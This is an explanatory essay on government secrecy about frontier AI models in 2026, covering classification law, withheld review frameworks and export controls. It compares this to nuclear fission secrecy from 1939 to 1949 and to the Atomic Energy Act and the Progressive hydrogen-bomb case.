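# Government Secrecy Around Frontier AI: Classification, Public Oversight and Arms Races

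## What governments keep secret about AI, and by what legal means

Government secrecy around frontier AI means that states hide, or make others hide, information about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models. This secrecy spread quickly in 2026. In June the US government ordered a review of new frontier models that depends on a classified test. Information is classified when the state has formally marked it secret and can punish anyone who discloses it without authority. Ten days after the order, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to cut foreigners off from two models made by the American company Anthropic. In December US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but did not describe the discoveries.

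In the United States, private companies build frontier AI models, but officials designed the rules on state secrets for information that the government produces, buys or holds. A government that wants to keep something about a company's model secret therefore has to find a legal basis for doing so, and its choice determines who is denied the information and who can object.

### Five things that can be hidden

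Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's consent. Companies protect weights mainly through computer security, which may not stop a determined state. Two people cited by the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

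Training methods are the algorithms and engineering choices that turn data and computing power into a model. No human can read a model's weights, but engineers write methods down, discuss them and take them to their next employer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law might restrain dangerous AI, compares the chips that run AI to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

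A government or company can also hide a finding about what a model can do. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, disclosed that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Such a finding is sensitive even if the model's weights stay secure, because anyone who learns that an attack exists knows it is worth looking for.

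The US government also keeps the rules and thresholds of an AI test secret. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), requires a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer may learn its result, but the threshold is not public.

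Last, a programme's existence can itself be secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) described an undisclosed NSA effort to hold back AI and likened it to "a secret regulatory regime". Companies also use internal-only models that they have not released or, often, announced.

### Classified, withheld and company-confidential

Much of what governments hide about AI is unclassified information that officials decline to publish, called "withheld" here. Some of it is formally labeled controlled unclassified information, a category with its own executive order. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the secrecy system from inside the National Archives, reminded agencies that staff may not type classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that lack the proper protections (ISOO, 2026). Other withheld information has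 no label, and officials don't have to give a reason for keeping it back until somebody files a request or a lawsuit.

The leading example is the framework that tells AI companies how the June review works. The White House finished it by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, starting with which models it covers. The June order calls for a classified benchmark but does not label the framework classified. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, based a public-records request on that omission. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Hammond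 argued that the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege and that final decisions like this are "textbook public records". That argument would fail for a properly classified document, because the public-records law exempts those.

Withholding predates this administration. Under an order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, since revoked, the Commerce Department began requiring AI companies to report their safety test results. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) noted in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that six months later the department had published no rule or notice setting out what companies had to report. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the small Commerce Department centre that assesses AI models has also stopped publishing its research, and that members of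 Congress began asking why in August.

Companies decide which of their information to keep confidential, and trade-secret law and employment contracts help them enforce that choice. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that unreleased models of theirs found the weaknesses behind the December warning. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, though they plan to move their own systems to other encryption by mid-2027. Government access does not make such secrets public. The June order lets companies show officials a covered model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. Neither side has to publish the results or acknowledge that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains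 hidden*.

A citizen who wants to know whether the government considers a model dangerous may find that the company restricts access to the model, the threshold is classified, and nobody will release the rulebook, even though it is unclassified.

### Executive Order 13526

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, still set the rules for ordinary American classification in August 2026. It has three levels, based on the harm to national security that an official expects from a leak: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official must leave it unclassified, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

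Few people may make the original decision to classify information. The President and Vice President can, as can agency heads and other officials the President designates, and anyone to whom they delegate the power in writing. Everyone else who copies or summarises classified material only carries its existing markings forward.

An official with this power may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must be acting within that authority. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories, which include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". Disclosure must threaten to cause the damage described above. A model's ability to break into computers would easily fit the listed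 categories.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The clause on competition is clearly relevant to a market in which a few companies submit their products to secret tests. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. This keeps much academic work on AI from being classified, though a lot depends on who judges whether the relation is clear. Classification normally ends after ten years, or after up to 25 if an official finds the information sensitive enough.

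All these bans are weakened because outsiders cannot see the document and so cannot tell whether an official has hidden a blunder in it. People with authorised access may challenge a marking, and the order protects them from retaliation. Members of the public may ask an agency to review a document for release. Both routes end at an appeals panel of senior officials. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), director Michael Thomas reported a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline to answer. He announced reforms, including rulings that would settle many similar cases together. For now, appeals are a poor check on secrets about AI, because the backlog is long and developers replace their models every few months.

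### Why a privately built model falls outside

The condition that most limits the classification of AI information is that the government must own it, control it or have commissioned it. When a company trains a model with its own money on computers it owns or rents, the model's weights and the company's methods and test results don't meet this condition. They therefore fall outside the classification system by default, however dangerous they may be.

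Even a company that already does secret work for the government keeps much of this freedom. Under the federal regulation for contractors, eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, information that a contractor produces outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had received earlier and the government has a stake in the new information. A contractor who suspects that a discovery ought to be secret must protect it and send it to the interested agency, which under the executive order has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A NASA rule, in CustomsMobile's *§ 1203.405*, also illustrates the limit on classification. If NASA turns down a private proposal but thinks it would deserve classification under government jurisdiction, officials should tell the proposer why it should be safeguarded, unless the reasons are too sensitive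 to share.

The government can, however, classify what it makes itself, including the NSA's benchmark and the scores the agency obtains with it. A model can therefore be on sale to the public while its NSA scores are secret. The law is less clear about a model that a company lends to the agency before release. Executive Order 13526 does not define "control", and a government lawyer might argue that the NSA controls whatever it learns while it holds the model. The June order does not settle this question. It protects the company's intellectual property, and its review provisions cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

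Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a law before the government could classify private AI research, because no agency now has that power, and they expect the courts to resist. A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect free-speech law to protect algorithms, which people write for other people to read, but probably not model weights, which instruct a machine. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict weights, which companies already keep secret, than algorithmic ideas, which spread by conversation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so this remains a forecast.

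Some other legal tools do cover privately held information. Restricted Data, the US category for nuclear weapons information, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. An invention secrecy order forbids a patent applicant from disclosing the invention. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or data abroad, and US law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Companies can also accept secrecy terms by contract in return for government work, and their staff need clearances, which involve background checks, before they see anything classified. In 2024 Bullock and colleagues counted export rules among the most promising existing tools for overseeing frontier models and thought the nuclear statute was somewhat unlikely to work without new legislation. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic supported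 their view of export rules.

### The dangers on each side

Openness can give a capability to a rival or a criminal, and nobody can take it back. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group had also built its own software around the model, so access alone was not enough. The encryption discoveries are a stronger argument for secrecy, because publishing them would help attackers before banks, hospitals and ministries had replaced the weak systems. That argument no longer applies once the systems are replaced.

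Secrecy can hide error and abuse. If the NSA set its threshold too high and let a dangerous model through, or adjusted it to favour one company, no outside scientist could notice. RUSI contrasts the American review with the European Union's AI Act, under which officials may also demand access to models, but under powers that anyone can look up. Publishing a test does, however, show a hostile programmer what the defenders are looking for. One commentator quoted by The Daily Signal in August accepted this argument for keeping the benchmark secret but still saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, because knowing who runs a review, which models it covers and what happens when a model fails would help an attacker very little.

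Secrecy also leaves other states to guess, and cautious governments assume the worst. Political scientists call the result a security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Suppose a country fears attacks on its power grid and sets up a secret team to find software flaws with AI, so that engineers can repair them. Its neighbour notices a new data centre and sees that researchers have dropped out of public view, but cannot tell what the work is for. The same tool can find flaws to attack, so the neighbour starts a secret team too, though neither country wanted a contest. A race is a competition in which each side speeds up or cuts precautions because it expects the other to get there first, and this one becomes a race when the neighbour drops three months of safety testing to avoid finishing second.

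Secrecy does not always drive an arms race. If the neighbour had never noticed the data centre, it would have had nothing to respond to, and a government that hides a programme completely may avoid provoking anyone for a while. Trouble comes when a rival knows that a programme exists but not what it is for. The American review is an example, since the order is public but the benchmark and the framework are not. A race can also start without secrecy. CBS News attributed the White House's continued backing for advanced AI, despite warnings from inside the industry, to a prevailing belief that the United States must outpace China. President Donald Trump called off a first signing of the review order, saying that the government should not slow innovation.

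## Nuclear fission research, 1939 to 1949

Physicists began the secrecy around the atomic bomb before any government asked them to. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom, a process physicists named fission. If the splitting atom releases new neutrons, and enough of them split other atoms, the resulting chain reaction releases enormous energy. Within eleven years both the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded bombs that worked this way. During those years, scientists and officials hid a few measurements at first and later laboratories and factories, while their rivals tried to infer from the silence what they were doing.

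### The physicists' own censorship

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the chain reaction in England in 1933 and feared it from the start. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the participants' papers and interviews, reports that leading British physicists rebuffed him. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the elements he then had in mind, and suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

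Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just left Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he doubted that a splitting uranium atom would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

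On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

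The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. That made a chain reaction barely possible, since it would die out if more than half the neutrons escaped or were absorbed. On March 15 German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding them back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority, and he asked the journal to wait.

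On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to take part. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

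Joliot refused. His team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. The team was mistaken, because the Washington group had seen a different kind of neutron, too rare to sustain a chain reaction. Weart also found reasons for the refusal unrelated to this mistake. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact pushed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb.

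The Columbia group then published too. In April Joliot's team estimated three to four neutrons per fission, and the news prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments. Weart credits this French paper with setting off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued to. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium for help with secrecy. He suggested paying extra to young physicists who gave up publication, since they still had reputations to build. In April 1940 an admiral observing the committee suggested in reply that the scientists censor themselves.

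Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, which was not yet true, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

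The censorship became general because of a failure in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley, who had not connected their work with fission, published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just been elected to the National Academy of Sciences, used a seat on one of its committees to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group passed the manuscripts around by mail, let harmless ones through and held the rest, promising authors that their papers would eventually be printed with the original date. Within a few weeks the group controlled all American publication on fission, without legal authority or government involvement.

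Breit's plan resembled Weisskopf's, but by then France was falling, a few editors could stop nearly every American paper, and the plan came from an insider at the National Academy. Fermi later remarked, in a passage that Mark and Scher quote, that physicists had started the secrecy, not generals or security officers. The historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* describes how the physicists' scheme rapidly gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, enforced strict compartmentalisation, so people learned only what their own jobs required.

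### Did a withheld number mislead Germany?

One paper that the Americans held back may have mattered more than the others. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily but absorbs almost none of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson, the student whose thesis Szilard had stopped, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs extremely few, so graphite would work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed hiding the figure, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to keep it secret.

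German physicists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbs many neutrons. They abandoned graphite for heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist, in a 2002 history of classification that Mark and Scher also quote, thought the German effort might have gone significantly differently.

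Other evidence makes the carbon figure look less decisive. Wellerstein writes on his blog, also called Restricted Data, that German scientists knew of the same routes to a bomb as the Americans at the same time, but judged the work harder and riskier. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly spare, and that anyone else was unlikely to succeed either. A correct figure for carbon would have given them a better reactor, but not the factories they needed to make a bomb.

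The two explanations can both be partly true, since the carbon error came first and a reactor programme short of heavy water must have made a bomb look further off. The withheld figure probably slowed German reactor research, but the case that it kept Germany from building a bomb is weak. The silence also affected other countries, since nobody outside the American group could use its figure to catch a mistake. The British also thought carbon an unlikely choice, and Soviet scientists did not at first take it seriously.

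It is also hard to say whether the wider secrecy succeeded against Germany. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He warned that the absence of a German bomb is not strong evidence of ignorance, since German officials might have had reports and not believed them.

### Flyorov's letter and the Soviet spies

Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing other war work. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He inferred that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

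Flyorov was right, but missing papers were weak evidence. American physicists might have stopped publishing because they were working on other weapons, as Soviet physicists were. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had proposed military work on uranium more than a year before Flyorov did, based mostly on papers published abroad.

By the time Flyorov wrote, Soviet intelligence had much better evidence. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1*, a set of notes from KGB files, records a report from New York, in about December 1941, on an explosive so powerful that its makers wanted the aeroplane to be more than 200 miles away when it went off. The officers handling the report guessed that the material was uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions easily, and planned to check with John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London. According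 to a review in The New York Review of Books, David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Cairncross was almost certainly also the Soviets' source for the Maud Report, in which a British government committee found that a bomb was feasible.

The reviewer thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made any difference without the spies. But Lavrenty Beria, who headed the secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were part of a British and American attempt to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Officials consulted several scientists without showing them the intelligence. Flyorov's inference at least did not depend on documents that a foreign service could have planted. The Wilson Center credits both the scientists' prodding and the spies for Stalin's decision to begin a small programme in late 1942 or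 early 1943. The spies probably counted for more, since they supplied a technical report and Flyorov supplied a suspicion.

The programme stayed small. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, pleaded with Beria for more support, citing the "colossal development" of the work abroad. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) shows that the security service was still collecting details of that work a few days later. Stalin's government knew about the American project for more than three years before racing against it. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the change to August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin set up a special committee under Beria to get the bomb as quickly as possible.

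### Racing a rival that was not there

The Americans knew much less about Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence on German work and assumed that the Germans were as clever as his own colleagues. This assumption helped his case for speeding up the project.

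By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no significant progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, and they could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. They saw no sign of the industry a bomb would need. Groves accepted in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wrote that the Americans could not rule one out until someone had explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

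The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Nazis had given several leading scientists university posts. The captured scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large store of their papers, as HistoryNet recounts. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one in a reasonable time. Groves remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

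The project continued, but one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He later said that his reason for being there had ended, though Wellerstein notes that other factors may have played a part. The Allies had begun the project to deter Hitler and were now preparing to bomb Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

Secrecy left almost nobody able to question that change. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few selected members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race. In June he told some of the same people that it had been in one "in the early part of this effort". They could not check either statement. Wellerstein observes that uncertainty about Germany was convenient for Groves, because a German bomb was so frightening that even a small chance of one could justify nearly anything. According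 to Restricted Data, the project's publicists heavily played up the race with Germany after Hiroshima, partly because it made a good story and partly because it seemed to justify the work.

### Fuchs, the Smyth Report and the Soviet bomb

Groves's compartments did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from spying for the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov knew from the Los Alamos material that plutonium needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides, and he decided to follow the American route. His deputy's team still had to check everything, because they could not be sure Fuchs's account was reliable.

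On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the *Smyth Report*, an introductory book on the bomb project's engineering and production by the Princeton physicist Smyth (1945). It described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. Groves had reviewed it personally, according to OSTI's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, a US government history. Wellerstein explains the book as an attempt to balance a democratic duty to inform the public against national security, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History follows his explanation. He could think of no other case of a state using a superweapon and then publishing a book on how it made the weapon.

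Soviet scientists read the report and used it to choose between methods, though it is hard to say how much it added to what Fuchs had given them. American citizens had no such source. The report was their first official account of what their government had built, and they probably learned more from it than Kurchatov did.

Even once they knew what to do, the Soviets still had most of the work ahead of them. They got uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and opened mines in Central Asia with prison labour. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946 and their plutonium reactor in June 1948. On August 29, 1949, they tested a bomb with the force of about twenty thousand tons of TNT. Their crash programme took four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project, in a country that the war had wrecked.

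The Soviet test came much earlier than the United States had expected. Holloway recalls in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that American estimates of the date had varied widely because they were based on very little information. Many soldiers and politicians in the West had thought the Soviet Union too backward to build a bomb for many years, but scientists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the purges of 1937 knew better. The US Naval Research Laboratory detected the explosion with a long-range system that was ready just in time. Without it the test might have stayed secret, since the Soviet Union said nothing about it until President Harry Truman announced it three weeks later.

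### The hydrogen bomb

The surprise strengthened the case for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing light atoms. Scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed developing it. Its advocates replied that a country that had built an atomic bomb so early might already be ahead on the next one. Truman sided with the advocates on January 31, 1950.

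Fuchs confessed that same month, too late to affect the decision, but Teller and others cited it as a reason to hurry. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe objected that every important point in the early American design had turned out to be wrong, so Fuchs could only have led the Soviets into the same failure. Teller feared that Fuchs had passed on a more useful idea, radiation implosion.

Russian archives later supported both men in part. Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion, though he denied this to the FBI, but Soviet designers did not see its significance. Until early 1954 they worked on a version of the failed American design alongside a workable one of their own. The archives also showed that intelligence from the United States had first interested the Soviets in a hydrogen bomb, and that Truman's decision made them hurry. The Americans had therefore helped bring about the all-out Soviet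 effort they had assumed was already under way, though they had no information about the Soviet hydrogen programme until its first test in August 1953.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

People worried about advanced AI have studied Szilard for more than a decade. In 2014, Grace interviewed the historian Alex Wellerstein for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that was studying early efforts to avert predicted dangers (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that her later study credited Szilard with limited or ambiguous success. The reviewed works disagree about secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, leaving rivals close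 behind. He therefore rejects plans to delay AI safety work until powerful AI is near, because the leader would have little time to spare. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest for materials. Fuchs's description of the bomb was useless without plutonium, and the Soviets took four years to make enough, whereas stolen model weights are already a finished product. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, want governments to control AI chips somewhat as they control bomb materials, but they concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Secrecy about weights therefore protects more than secrecy about bomb designs did, and a single leak does more harm. Training methods are closer to what Fuchs passed on, because a rival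 who learns one still has to get the chips and make the method work.

A second difference is that several private companies build frontier models, whereas the American government ran the whole bomb project and could limit what each scientist knew. The companies are in a position more like Joliot's in 1939, since each needs to show results to raise money and doubts that the others would hold back if it did. Szilard needed agreement from only a handful of laboratories and a few editors, and his first attempt still failed. Officials also can't simply impose secrecy on the companies, because AI has no counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear information under government control after the war.

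Some Americans want to remove this difference with a new Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build AI far more capable than humans would have to be secret, and therefore proceed without public input, but that a project of the necessary size probably could not stay hidden. The original Manhattan Project did proceed without public input. It only partly supports their second claim, because it stayed hidden from the American public for years but not from the Soviet Union.

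The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work. Soviet scientists could then choose among methods without fearing that the whole effort was hopeless. AI companies similarly show rivals what is possible every time they release a model, and rivals can also test the model to measure how far behind they are. No AI release has affected opinion as Hiroshima did, though, and several of the works that Hatz reviews point out that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about the dangers of the bomb.

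When companies keep models internal, outsiders have to guess from what those companies no longer publish, as Flyorov did with fission research. Companies can also reveal a capability while hiding how it works, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the encryption flaws. Breit's committee would have withheld the methods too, but every rival still learned that an AI system could find such flaws.

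## The Atomic Energy Act, the Progressive case and AI models

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended the Manhattan Project's secrecy into peacetime. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) identifies it and its 1954 replacement as the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting information. Ordinary classification applies only to information the government owns, controls or commissions. The nuclear statutes have no such limit, and officials have long claimed that they cover ideas private citizens develop independently. If the officials are right, the law may also cover what an AI model writes.

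### Restricted Data

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Act, in December 1945, let scientists share basic results freely and allowed a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to restrict only technical know-how. Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee then gave up the distinction between science and know-how, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The senators changed one section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and put sensitive nuclear information into a single category called Restricted Data.

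The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" or "born classified" because they are secret before anyone reviews or marks them, and they stay secret until officials remove them from the category. Under Executive Order 13526, by contrast, an official must act to classify information. When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of documents that were secret by default, and it needed more than a year to release any substantial amount.

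From 1954, Congress let private companies see some Restricted Data if they followed the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. It also told officials to release whatever they could without undue risk. Under the U.S. Code, officials may move data on the military use of nuclear weapons into the ordinary classification system, and may later return weapon design information moved this way to the Restricted Data category.

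Under *42 USC 2274*, someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

Congress never said plainly whether the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules apply to a person who has had no contact with government secrets. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was "considerable indication" that they did, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt, which Congress didn't do. The question hardly mattered while government contractors did all the important work, but by the 1960s companies were spending their own money on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium.

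The Commission's staff responded in 1964 with a draft rule covering nuclear information produced by anyone, including people who had never worked for the government. A Justice Department lawyer doubted in 1965 that the Act authorised such a rule, although the department later accepted a softened version. A New York City Bar Association committee pointed out that Congress had not clearly considered private data in either 1946 or 1954. The commissioners postponed the rule for the last time in 1969 and never issued it. They went back to "no-fund" contracts, under which a company received no money but accepted secrecy. Ten years later, officials still claimed a power over private ideas that no regulation spelled out and no court had tested.

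### Morland's article

The test came from *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, thought secrecy about nuclear weapons gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions they ought to make. Howard Morland, a freelancer writing for the magazine, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them for him.

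On February 27, 1979, the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, and asked officials to check its accuracy. They found Restricted Data in it. On March 1 and 2 they told the editors that publication would break the law and help foreign nations build thermonuclear weapons, and they offered to help rewrite the offending parts. Their objection also strongly suggested that the draft was accurate, since the government would have had little reason to fight over an inaccurate description. The magazine refused to change the article, and the government sued.

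The government admitted that some of Morland's facts were public. It argued that public facts can become secret when somebody selects, combines and explains them, and that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Suppose a library holds two hundred published statements about how a machine might work, of which only ten are both true and important. An unpublished list of those ten can save a rival years of trial and error, even though every statement on it is public.

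Hans Bethe, the physicist who had played down the value of Klaus Fuchs's spying, swore for the government that the article's main concepts did not appear in the public literature, but a defence expert drew on one of Bethe's own published articles. The magazine also relied on a 1945 appeals court decision overturning the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on American aircraft production for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations. The court had stressed that anyone who made the effort could lawfully have found the same material.

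### The injunction and its collapse

Federal district judge Robert Warren had to decide whether to impose a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested that the government might stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

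On March 26, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of the article. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and whose disclosure no specific statute had forbidden. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and he compared publishing it to publishing troop movements. His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear annihilation.

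A judge who reasons this way, weighing only the size of the worst outcome, will rule for the government whenever it can describe a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. The reasoning also fits badly with a test that requires immediate damage, because a foreign government would have had to read the article, build the necessary industry and use the weapon before anyone came to harm. Warren's ruling is weaker support for born secrecy than its fame suggests. He found the statute neither vague nor too broad, but he did not discuss the born-secret idea directly, and he said he would have granted the injunction without the statute.

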